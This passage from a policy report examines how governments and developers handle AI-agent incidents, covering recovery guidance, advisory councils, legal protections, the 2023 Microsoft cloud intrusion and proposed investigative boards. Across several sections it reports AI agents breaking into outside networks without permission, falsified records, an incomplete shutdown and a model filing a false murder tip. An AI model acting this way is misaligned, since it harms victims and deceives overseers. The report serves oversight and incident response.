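Before restarting its agents, a developer should rebuild the system from versions it has verified and repair or report any flaw the agents used. It should also check that its safeguards work and that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. Someone then records the decision to restart and the risk the company has accepted. An outside inspector could use this record to find out who allowed a run to continue, a question that OpenAI left out of METR's investigation.

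Incidents during training need extra care. A model learns from whatever its training rewards, so a poor correction could reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or teach the model to hide it better. The agencies therefore ask for "training-safe recovery", meaning repairs that avoid both outcomes. Few governments could judge whether a developer had achieved this unless they tested the retrained model themselves.

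The developer should tell everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including those whose machines the agents used only to reach another target. It should share timelines and transcripts with those organisations' own response teams. It must make any reports the law requires, and the agencies also ask it to report control incidents and near misses voluntarily to CAISSI and the NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, as well as the damage. The Vanguard USA adds that the agencies want details made public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

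OpenAI's email to Services Australia would have been much clearer if it had followed this advice and opened with what the agent did. The guidance would also have given Services Australia a reason to ask for the transcript, but no way to compel its release.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that the practices do little for the victims. He counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and about half of these incidents reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the document's main audience. He recommends that organisations keep their own records out of agents' reach and verify what an agent reports about itself. His company sells security services,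 but the advice is sound, and the falsified records at OpenAI support it.

NIST intends to revise its main incident response guide and may add a second part on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It also wants to form a community of interest, which could run tabletop exercises in which participants talk through an imagined emergency. The community's membership would be similar to an advisory council's, but NIST would use it to improve publications, and the plan does not include having it advise officials during a real incident.

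### From threats to protection

By November the task force had changed its approach. At its meeting on the 12th, it discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. A federal law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

*توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a summary of a Bloomberg report in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, says that the task force's officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer. They hoped this would persuade AI companies to report serious incidents. The information comes from one unnamed official.

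Such a policy could go further than a limited-use protection, because it could excuse the incident itself, even if investigators found the evidence elsewhere. It would still leave the company with many legal worries, because a federal agency's decision not to act cannot stop a state from suing. Within about a week of the meeting, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

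Developers' lawyers are already responding to the risk. Green expects the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and so to influence contracts, insurance and lawsuits, which would give the guidance some legal force. But she advises companies to consider running their investigations under a lawyer's direction, which helps keep the findings out of court. Companies that follow this advice may preserve the evidence, as the agencies ask, but share less of it. Hoefer describes the same problem. A candid report of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

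### The accord's auditors

Under the White House accord, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems behave as designed. They also agreed to try to ensure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. The accord has no legal force, though Trump calls it "morally binding".

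On 3 December officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to agree on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Microsoft and Amazon, which also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, were not at the meeting.

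An auditor who already knows a company could help the government considerably in an emergency. However, the published milestones do not require the auditor to tell the government about an incident, and the company chooses and pays the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers keep working with them. Illinois at least forbids its auditors to have a financial interest in the developer. Companies also have only about three months between signing the accord and the December deadline, so some may hire whichever firm is available.

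### Voluntary practices or binding rules

Voluntary guidance has advantages. The agencies could publish it quickly, revise it easily and define incidents broadly, because no company faces a fine for getting the definition wrong. A law with the same definition might give officials more reports of trivial events than they could handle. Clayton also wants "candid and comprehensive" talks that do not delay developers' work, and companies may speak more freely to an agency that cannot punish them.

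But a request is weakest for incidents a developer would rather hide, which are among those governments most need to hear about. GovAI argues that present arrangements do not reliably ensure that anyone reports incidents or investigates them independently. The public learned of the recent incidents from the companies themselves, victims, outside researchers and government testers. A narrower duty to notify the owner of any system that an agent enters without permission would cover the worst cases and leave milder ones to voluntary reporting.

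California is considering much stronger measures. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes recommendations from a panel of four experts, which Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November. The panel would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to report a wider range of incidents. State officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and developers would have to show in advance that they could carry one out. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies itself, which would remove much of the pressure that Saurous described.

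These are proposals, and Newsom will soon hand over to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra. The shutdown power would also depend on officials who could judge when to use it. But demonstrating a shutdown in advance would address the weakness that OpenAI's incomplete shutdown exposed in July.

### A small group at the top

The task force has some of the strengths of a core group. It has four leaders, a clear chairman and direct access to the President, and it responded to Anthropic's disclosure within a day. Officials this senior can reach a chief executive by phone and settle disputes between departments, which nobody did for Services Australia in the days after OpenAI's email arrived.

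The task force is less suited to running a response. Its leaders all have other demanding jobs, and its 120-day term leaves little time to practise. Its members can demand a report from a developer, but they would need CAISSI or the NSA to explain it and CISA to act on it. CISA was on its third acting director in June. A lead agency with permanent staff could do this work between emergencies and call on the four officials when it needed their authority.

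Kupor's department, the Office of Personnel Management, may provide part of the missing expertise. A presidential memorandum in June told it to create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a pool of outside AI experts whom the government vets in advance and can call on when needed. Early vetting would save time in an emergency, but experts who work for frontier developers would have to stay out of incidents at their own companies.

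Like the EU's scientific panel, a reserve of AI experts would lack knowledge of hospitals or water systems. The task force has promised to consult infrastructure operators, consumer groups and civil liberties advocates, but it has not announced a standing council through which they could advise it during an incident.

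## Cross-sector councils for American critical infrastructure

In March 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a standing council through which infrastructure operators could advise the federal government. DHS abolished it in March 2025 and launched a replacement in July 2026. CIPAC's founders did not have AI developers in mind, but they had to solve a problem that any council advising on AI incidents would share. Its members needed to discuss sensitive matters with officials in private, and American law generally requires such meetings to be public.

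### Private advice and the open-meeting law

The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers groups that Congress, presidents or agencies create to get expertise and policy advice from outside the federal government, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024). An agency normally has to balance such a group's membership, announce its meetings, open them to the public and keep public records. These rules let people see which companies are trying to influence the government.

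But a water company cannot describe an unrepaired flaw in an open meeting without telling attackers about it. When the Department of Homeland Security (2006) founded CIPAC, it cited an earlier advisory body's concern that attackers could use such information to cause failures that spread from one kind of infrastructure to another. The department also expected companies to share more if they could do it in private.

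The provision on *Advisory committees* in the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt a committee from the open-meeting law, but the Secretary must publish a notice identifying the committee's purpose and membership. The committee ends after two years unless the Secretary extends it, which the Secretary can do any number of times.

The exemption matters mainly when a group gives advice collectively. A company that warns an agency is not an advisory committee, but 20 companies that meet at the government's request to agree on a recommendation may well be one. An advisory council for AI incidents would make recommendations as a group, so an American version would need a similar exemption or would have to meet in public.

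### How CIPAC worked

Each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, water and communications, had its own council of owners, operators and trade associations. These councils chose their own members and ran themselves. Each had a government counterpart, chaired by the federal agency responsible for the sector. Groups drawn from several sectors dealt with problems that affected more than one.

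The Department of Homeland Security's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) allowed members to share threat information, plan, and work on incident response, but gave CIPAC no authority to make federal policy. Meetings were normally closed, but every council had to publish its charter and a current list of members so the public could see who was advising the government. CISA worked with the councils to ensure that enough members had security clearances to receive classified warnings.

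### The gap and the replacement

Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished CIPAC during a wider closure of advisory bodies. In a letter published by GPA Midstream (2025), electricity, oil and gas associations asked her the same month for an alternative that would preserve the exemption. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) reports that the oil and natural gas sector then stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until legal protection returned.

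CISA still had the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its forum for working with companies. It had held tabletop exercises on AI in 2024 and issued an AI playbook in January 2025. The Energy Department and the NSA had similar centres. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official argues that none of them replaced the sector councils as a steady forum where industry could give the government a collective view.

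On 1 July 2026 DHS announced the successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It keeps the exemption from the open-meeting law and has an initial term of two years. It can have sector, regional and cross-sector councils, as well as industry councils for businesses that serve several sectors. Cloud companies and data centre operators had no natural place in the old system, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*. Frontier developers could join them in an industry council, or sit with hospitals and utilities on a cross-sector council. The former CISA official suggests AI threats as a subject for a cross-sector council.

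The larger change is that CISA's director now approves the members, can remove them and can appoint others. This could help CISA bring in a company that an established sector council would have excluded. It also lets the agency remove a member whose advice it dislikes, which makes the council less useful as an independent check on officials.

### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026, the day after Hugging Face expelled OpenAI's agents, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, describes the plan without using that name. The group it describes is evidently Gold Eagle, since accounts of both trace them to the executive order of 2 June and give the same purpose.

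The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with help from CISA and the Pentagon, according to CyberScoop. Participation is voluntary and open to AI developers, makers of open-source software and operators of critical infrastructure. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said developers of open-source AI models were included but did not name any. Without a public list, outsiders cannot tell whether all the leading developers take part.

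Frontier models can now find software flaws faster than many organisations can repair them. Gold Eagle is supposed to stop participants from scanning the same software twice, check whether reported flaws are real, decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute them, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The White House says the platform had begun receiving and ranking reports from several industries by the time it launched.

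The White House announcement covers vulnerabilities and does not mention incidents at AI developers. After the Hugging Face attack, Gold Eagle could have helped other companies fix the flaws the agents exploited. It has no announced process for telling those companies that hundreds of agents are at large, who is running them, or whether the developer has stopped them all.

A developer could report a flaw to Gold Eagle without mentioning that its own agent had used the flaw to break into someone's network. OpenAI's email to Services Australia may have caused similar confusion. Gold Eagle could prevent such confusion by asking everyone who reports a flaw whether anyone, including an AI agent, has already exploited it. If so, its staff could pass the report to whoever handles incidents.

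### What legal protection covers

Experts disagree about how much legal protection ANCHOR-CI offers. FDD, a Washington think tank, writes that it preserves CIPAC's protections. Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections. The article quotes Errol Weiss, security chief at the health sector's information-sharing body, who wants the government to address the legal risks that keep companies from sharing information.

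Part of the disagreement may come from confusing privacy with immunity. The provision that allowed CIPAC's exemption concerns open meetings and does not mention lawsuits. The exemption also does not keep documents secret, because people can still request them under the Freedom of Information Act. Much of the other protection that companies want comes from a separate statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

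| A company's worry | What addresses it |
|---|---|
| The public or the press will attend the meeting | ANCHOR-CI's exemption from the open-meeting law |
| Someone will request the information under the Freedom of Information Act | The 2015 law |
| Someone will sue the company for sharing it | The 2015 law |
| Sharing it with competitors will look like collusion | The 2015 law |
| Sharing it will waive the confidentiality of legal advice | The 2015 law |
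| Someone will sue over damage the company's AI agent caused | Neither |

An unnamed former official claimed in CyberScoop's *Sources* that the 2015 law protects only "one to one" conversations between a company and the government, whereas CIPAC had protected companies speaking to a group. That reading seems too narrow. The public power association APPA says the law also covers sharing among private entities and gives limited protection from antitrust claims. Companies may still have been more willing to speak inside CIPAC because they believed it protected them, whether or not a court would have agreed.

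The 2015 law covers only "cyber threat indicators", which are technical details that help defenders recognise an attack, and "defensive measures" against one. The details of how OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face would probably qualify. A transcript showing why they joined the attack less clearly qualifies, and the false murder tip from Anthropic's model involved no intrusion. A developer might therefore be protected when it explains how an agent broke in, but not when it explains why or describes a failure that is not a cyberattack.

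### A law with an expiry date

The 2015 law had a ten-year term and lapsed on 1 October 2025. Congress revived it later that autumn until 30 January 2026, and it lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed another extension on 3 February. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, that extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date. Companies that had shared information during the gaps therefore regained their legal protection, though they could not have known this would happen when they decided whether to share.

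A stopgap funding bill in September moved the expiry date again, to 11 December 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) shows that the date was unchanged on 23 November.

The House has passed a longer extension, to 2035, in the annual defence bill, and 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep it. A Senate vote to start debating its own version failed 50 to 46 in July, and debate had not begun by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House text would add a definition of AI and address AI used for cybersecurity, but neither change clearly covers a developer's report about its own misbehaving agent.

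If the law lapses again, companies can still report incidents, and those legally required to do so still must. But their lawyers would have to reassess the risk during an emergency, when the government most needs a quick answer. A permanent law would help a council set up to save time work better.

### Members with something to gain

A frontier developer with a seat on a council would have a conflict of interest if its own agents broke into a hospital network. The other members would need its knowledge, but it would have reasons to play down the danger or argue against withdrawing the model. CIPAC's charter required participants to report possible conflicts promptly to a CISA official, who could then impose remedies.

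The charter also allowed experts from outside the member organisations to supply technical information, but not to lead a group or help form its advice. This rule would suit a developer in this position, which could answer the council's questions and leave before the council formed its advice.

The developer's competitors would have a conflict of interest too. If Anthropic's representative recommends that OpenAI withdraw a model, some of OpenAI's customers may move to Anthropic. It would be safer if all the developers only answered questions, and hospitals, utilities and independent researchers decided what to advise. A hospital that uses the model also has an interest in keeping it online, but one reason to have a hospital on the council is to explain that interest to officials.

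Recusal works only once someone knows whose model is responsible, and nobody knew that for a week after the Hugging Face attack ended. An OpenAI representative could have advised on the attack in good faith during that week. When an attack appears to involve an AI agent of unknown origin, the council should ask each member developer to search its own recent runs before offering an opinion.

CIPAC's non-federal members were unpaid representatives who spoke openly for their sectors and did not count as government employees. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major cyberattacks, made its outside members special government employees and could ask them to sign non-disclosure agreements (Department of Homeland Security, *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2022). CIPAC's approach suits a discussion of how an outage would affect hospitals, but anyone who reads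 a developer's confidential logs should probably accept the board's stricter terms.

Members may also profit from what they hear. A security firm could learn which companies need its services, and a developer could learn how a competitor's safeguards failed. Officials sometimes cited comments from CIPAC meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule protects the speaker but doesn't stop a listener from using the information commercially. CIPAC also required annual training in ethics and information sharing. A more effective precaution would be to give each member only the information its sector needs. A hospital has to know which system is at risk and how to protect it, but it usually doesn't need to see the developer's transcripts.

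ANCHOR-CI's founding notice leaves most of these matters open. HSToday reports that the notice omits many of the rules on ethics, meetings and records in CIPAC's charter. It expects later bylaws to include them. CISA could use those bylaws to write a recusal rule for AI developers before it needs one.

### Getting a large council to act quickly

A council that represents 16 sectors is too large to advise on an agent while it is still moving between networks. CIPAC was also slow to set up new groups. The former official who spoke to CyberScoop complained that each new council needed its own charter and the Secretary's approval. FDD mentions lengthy efforts to reach consensus within an industry.

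CIPAC's charter did offer a faster route for urgent threats. The agency responsible for a sector could consult the CISA official who oversaw CIPAC's meetings, then create a temporary group, chair it alone and choose its members. In an emergency, CISA could skip the public announcement of a meeting. During an attack on hospitals, for example, the health department could have called together a few hospital security chiefs, a cloud provider and an AI researcher while the full council waited for a summary.

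A small group can miss an affected sector, so someone still has to warn the other sectors. Under ANCHOR-CI, CISA's director could choose the group and use the wider councils to pass on the group's warnings. CISA may struggle to find the staff for this. Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026) reported in April that cuts had reached CISA's Stakeholder Engagement Division, whose council management offices had supported CIPAC.

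## Microsoft and the American cyber response system, 2020 to 2025

Since 2016 the federal government has had a procedure for coordinating a few agencies' response to a single major cyberattack. It used the procedure after the SolarWinds attack of December 2020 and in March 2021, when hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software. In 2023 hackers broke into the email service that Microsoft runs on its own computers, and agencies had to rely on the company for much of what they knew. A review board of officials and outside experts later explained most of what had gone wrong, although it could not compel anyone to answer questions.

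### The directive's division of labour

President Obama issued *Presidential Policy Directive* 41 (White House, 2016) in July 2016. It sets out three lines of work that agencies pursue at the same time in any cyber incident. For "significant" incidents, which are likely to harm national security, the economy, public safety or similar interests, the directive names an agency to lead each line.

| Line of work | Lead | Main tasks |
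|---|---|---|
| Threat response | FBI | Investigate at the victim's site, collect evidence, identify the attacker, find other victims |
| Asset response | Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA | Help victims protect and repair their systems, warn others at risk |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Combine what the government knows about the threat and find the gaps |

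A federal agency that is a victim must also look after its own operations, staff and customers. If the victim is a company, the government normally leaves that work to the company.

In a significant incident, the lead agencies work together in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which lasts only as long as that incident. The National Security Council or any two of the agencies that regularly handle such incidents can form one. The group may also include companies, state or foreign governments, and the agency responsible for an affected sector.

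This resembles a core group, but no lead agency is responsible for the whole response. Each agency keeps control of its own staff and powers, which makes the group easy to start in an emergency but leaves the White House to settle disagreements.

Two of the directive's rules are relevant to AI incidents. The first agency to learn of an incident must rapidly tell the others, which would have helped in Australia after the Medicare breach. Agencies must also generally let the affected company decide how to notify other companies and the public. This rule is considerate to an ordinary victim, but a cloud company or AI developer may be the source of danger to others and have reasons to say little.

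The directive gives the group no new power to demand a company's records. It also covers only events that endanger computers, networks or the information on them. The Hugging Face attack would qualify as a cyber incident, but the visa applications from Anthropic's model probably would not.

### SolarWinds and Exchange

The government learned the scale of the SolarWinds attack partly from a private company. On 13 December 2020, the security firm FireEye disclosed that state-backed hackers had used SolarWinds software to plant a backdoor. The FBI, CISA and ODNI announced a coordination group three days later, according to TechTarget's *CISA*.

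By 5 January 2021 the group had its own account of the attack. The *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), issued by the FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA, described the attacker as "likely Russian in origin". According to Dark Reading's *FBI, CISA, NSA & ODNI Cite Russia in Joint Statement*, the group regarded the campaign as mostly intelligence-gathering and had found fewer than ten federal agencies that the hackers had actually attacked. Intelligence services and investigators are well placed to reach such findings, and SolarWinds could hardly have reached them for the government.

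In March 2021, while the SolarWinds investigation was still under way, Microsoft reported that hackers were exploiting flaws in several versions of Exchange Server, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Many organisations, including federal agencies, ran this email software on their own premises. The National Security Council formed a second group, and on 15 March companies joined a meeting of its leaders for the first time.

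The White House chose these companies for their "specific insights to this incident", according to *Statement by White House Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021). The meeting covered how many systems remained unpatched, how hackers were exploiting them, and how the government and companies could respond together. MeriTalk noted that the White House did not name the companies, though SC Media listed Microsoft among them. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether anyone at the meeting represented the victims.

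Defense Daily reported that the White House also asked Microsoft for a simple fix for small businesses, which struggled to pay for professional help. Microsoft produced a one-click tool. Officials could make this request without understanding the software in depth, but they needed to know who was still exposed and why.

The government also had technical knowledge of its own. In April 2021 it discovered more flaws in Exchange and told Microsoft, which released patches on the 13th. Neuberger announced in *Statement from Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021) that all federal agencies had to install them immediately. Six days later she stood down both coordination groups because far more owners had patched their systems and the number of victims had fallen, according to FCW's *White House stands down groups tackling SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* (2021).

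An organisation that runs its own email server can examine and unplug it, but has to install every repair itself. In a cloud service, the provider can repair the system for all customers at once, but customers see only the records the provider gives them. Models with public weights and closed models differ in much the same way.

### The theft of email from Microsoft's cloud

In May 2023 a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud service. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group entered 503 personal accounts and accounts at 22 organisations. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

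The State Department noticed first. It paid for a premium licence that included a log of access to individual mailboxes, and its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual activity in that log. The alert went off several times on 16 June. It had produced false alarms before, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

The department needed both the log and people who knew what normal access looked like. Few if any of the other victims had bought the premium licence, and the Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail. Microsoft had not itself detected the intrusion.

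At first Microsoft assumed the hackers had stolen passwords or broken into someone's device. On 26 June it realised they were forging tokens, the digital passes that show a user has already logged in. They signed the forgeries with a Microsoft key from 2016, which the company had planned to retire in March 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Together the key and the flaw gave the hackers access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

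Microsoft believed it had shut the hackers out by 27 June. The Board's dates are slightly inconsistent, because it says the key was cancelled on 24 June, two days before Microsoft understood the key's role. Microsoft then developed 46 hypotheses about the theft, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer. Nine months later it still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key, and it lacked the logs that might have shown this.

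### What the agencies could find out

The government had one important source besides Microsoft: a copy of a server that the hackers had rented from an American hosting company. It had obtained the copy through legal process by 21 June, and the FBI and CISA each analysed it. The copy gave investigators information about the hackers' methods and later revealed another compromised State Department account.

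CISA also tried to reproduce the attack. It could not forge a token without the stolen key, so it imitated the later steps using its own tokens. It found that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the premium log. CISA could therefore tell other agencies what to look for without knowing how the key had been stolen, but agencies without the premium log could not check for those traces.

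On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that hackers had broken in and taken data two days earlier. Records later showed that they had first entered on 6 June. Microsoft could switch on better logging, but it had not collected the earlier data for customers that, like Commerce, lacked the premium licence. It shared only part of the information from its internal monitoring, and Commerce could not fully assess its losses.

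Following Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrongly suspected that the hackers were stealing tokens from victims' devices, particularly iPhones and iPads, and spent two days collecting as many devices as it could. The British victims had no enhanced logs either, so the NCSC could not easily check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

Microsoft was reluctant to share information with CISA until it was more certain of the cause. This is understandable, given how its early advice turned out in Britain, but the agencies had to act in the meantime. Detailed briefings began after CISA contacted the company about its own investigation. A developer could help agencies more by sharing early findings and saying what it does not yet know, as the Board later recommended.

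Warning the victims was difficult. Microsoft knew which accounts the hackers had targeted, but legal and contractual limits restricted what it could tell the government without the victims' consent. It sent emails, text messages and other alerts, which some recipients took for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email telling him to change his password might be fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link in the email. A month later, the FBI told him that hackers had been in his account.

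On 10 July Microsoft lawfully gave the FBI a list of the American accounts. The FBI had found that people were ignoring the company's messages. People were more likely to believe an official, so the FBI decided to notify every account owner it could identify, with help from other agencies. The NCSC gave the most sensitive British victims individual briefings.

### How the Board investigated

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to study major incidents after the event. On 11 August 2023 the Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, asked it to examine this intrusion and the security of cloud identity systems in general. Eight officials from federal agencies including CISA, the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department took part, along with four outsiders from a bank, Verizon, a think tank and the non-profit Center for Internet Security.

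The Board had no subpoena power. It asked for briefings and written answers, and heard from 20 organisations, including victims, security companies, British and Canadian agencies, and Microsoft's competitors Amazon, Google and Oracle. The Board said Microsoft cooperated fully.

The report, published on 2 April 2024 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*), concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft replaced its consumer signing keys by hand until doing so caused a large outage in 2021. It then stopped replacing them altogether and had no system to warn staff that a key was too old.

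The Board could be this definite without knowing how the hackers stole the key because it compared Microsoft with its competitors. After a Chinese hacking campaign in 2009, for instance, Google rebuilt its identity system so that, where possible, it could check whether it had issued a token. Microsoft's system accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued. However the hackers stole the key, it would have been useless in 2023 if it had expired on time. A similar comparison could help a government judge an AI developer's safeguards before anyone understands why a model misbehaved.

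The Board also found that Microsoft had left a false explanation online. In a blog post of 6 September 2023, the company said its investigation had found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails, and that the hackers had probably taken it from there. Microsoft realised soon afterwards that it had found no such file. It told the Board in November but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions.

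Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought the company had found the cause would also think it had closed the gap. OpenAI's early explanation of the Hugging Face attack was also wrong. An official body that keeps asking questions for months can catch such errors, but Microsoft's customers had the wrong information for six months.

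### What a subpoena would have added

A subpoena could not have produced logs that Microsoft never kept. It also might not have revealed why the company took so long to correct its post, since Microsoft said that explaining its deliberations would disclose legally privileged advice. To investigate the theft, the government would have needed a record-keeping rule in force before the intrusion. The Board therefore recommended that cloud companies log all access to signing keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires.

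Subpoena power matters more when a company refuses to talk. Microsoft sold email to the departments whose officials were questioning it, and a refusal would have embarrassed it in the report. A developer with little government business might be more willing to risk that embarrassment. The Board was also lucky that many other parties held evidence. If an incident is confined to a developer's own test environment, there may be no customer with its own logs, as the State Department had, and no hosting company to search.

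Much of the Board's account still rests on what Microsoft told it, though the Board carefully separates what the company believed from what Microsoft could prove. Shostack + Friends' *CSRB Report on Microsoft* called the Board's report a well-earned rebuke and said the Board had given the company the benefit of the doubt.

The Board made 25 nonbinding recommendations. It said cloud companies should give customers security logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. It also said they should report suspected attacks by foreign states to the US government, even if no law requires it, and correct significant errors promptly. For serious cases, the Board wanted a distinctive phone alert so that victims would stop mistaking warnings for fraud.

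Under one recommendation, CISA would ask the major cloud companies every year which protections they use and publish the results, naming any company that declined to answer. This would partly substitute for legal compulsion. CAISI could do the same with developers' incident plans without a new law, although companies that depend on few public customers would feel less pressure.

### What Microsoft changed

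Microsoft made its most urgent repairs before the Board began work. By early July 2023 it had fixed the flaw that let consumer keys open business accounts, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring. By the time the Board published its report, Microsoft had also stopped charging extra for detailed logs.

In November 2023, the month it began briefing the Board, Microsoft announced a wider security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Rob Joyce of the NSA, who sat on the Board, praised the company's work on ageing systems and basic security (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). His post is dated four days after the report's publication, so it is poor evidence of the report's effect. The Board thought Microsoft had much further to go. In January 2024 the company had disclosed that Russian hackers had broken into its corporate email, and the Board took this separate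 intrusion as a sign that the weaknesses remained.

The corrected blog post is the change that most clearly resulted from the Board's questions. The inquiry may have sped up the others, but Microsoft was already under pressure from customers and the government. The published findings can't explain its reforms, which began earlier.

### Independence and dismissal

In January 2024, while the Microsoft review was under way, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing on the Board's record (*The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). One objection to the Board's membership is that it included officials from CISA, the FBI and the NSA, which had all helped respond to the intrusion. The Board's report recommends better government standards and notification, but it barely assesses how well those agencies performed. Australia's rapid review of the Medicare breach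 had the same weakness.

Microsoft could fairly object that its competitors supplied the standard the Board measured it against, because the report's descriptions of Google's, Amazon's and Oracle's protections come from those companies' own briefings.

In the Board's defence, officials bring security clearances and experience that outsiders often lack. The State and Commerce departments, the main federal victims, had no seat on the Board, and none of its four outside members worked for Microsoft or the three competitors. The proposed annual check by CISA would also have tested the competitors' claims. These are reasonable answers to objections about Microsoft, but they are weaker evidence that the Board could have criticised CISA.

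The Board's dependence on the department proved a more serious weakness. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the Board's members. At the time, the Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American phone and broadband networks, according to *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, 2026), a partisan newsletter relaying other outlets. No report from that investigation is known to have appeared.

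Puri blames the dismissal of the Board's members for later cyberattacks, which is unconvincing because the Board studied attacks after they had happened. The clearer harm is the loss of findings that phone companies and agencies could have used to improve their defences. The department may not have singled out the Board, since it abolished CIPAC two months later in a wider closure of advisory bodies. But investigators who might have to criticise the government need more protection than these members had.

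### Proposals for a new board

Two bills of autumn 2026 would create a successor that also covers AI. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the first in September, arguing that the public cannot rely on companies with little incentive to disclose their failures. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the President would appoint five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, with no more than three from the same party. The board would have its own engineers and forensic experts and could subpoena witnesses.

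After the Hugging Face attack, such a board could have asked OpenAI the questions that METR's agreed scope left out. Witnesses might be more candid because the board would not assign legal fault. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the bill would also set up voluntary, anonymised reporting of near misses, though anonymity may be hard to preserve when only a handful of companies train frontier models.

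Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. The Act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, with rules on conflicts of interest and access to information, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Members would need a majority vote to open an investigation, and their findings would not create legal liability. Placing the board in CISA would give the board technical support, but CISA handles many of the incidents the board would review. A companion bill would help CISA recruit AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories.

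The ROOT CAUSE Act came during a run of technology failures, including a Microsoft outage that disrupted email. The top US homeland security official blamed ageing computers and ruled out cyberattacks, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). An independent board could check such a statement if its mandate let it investigate before anyone had confirmed an attack.

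Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress and that many have promised to investigate AI companies. That may improve the prospects of Markey's version, although Trump would still have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

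## DigiNotar and the Dutch ICT Response Board, 2011

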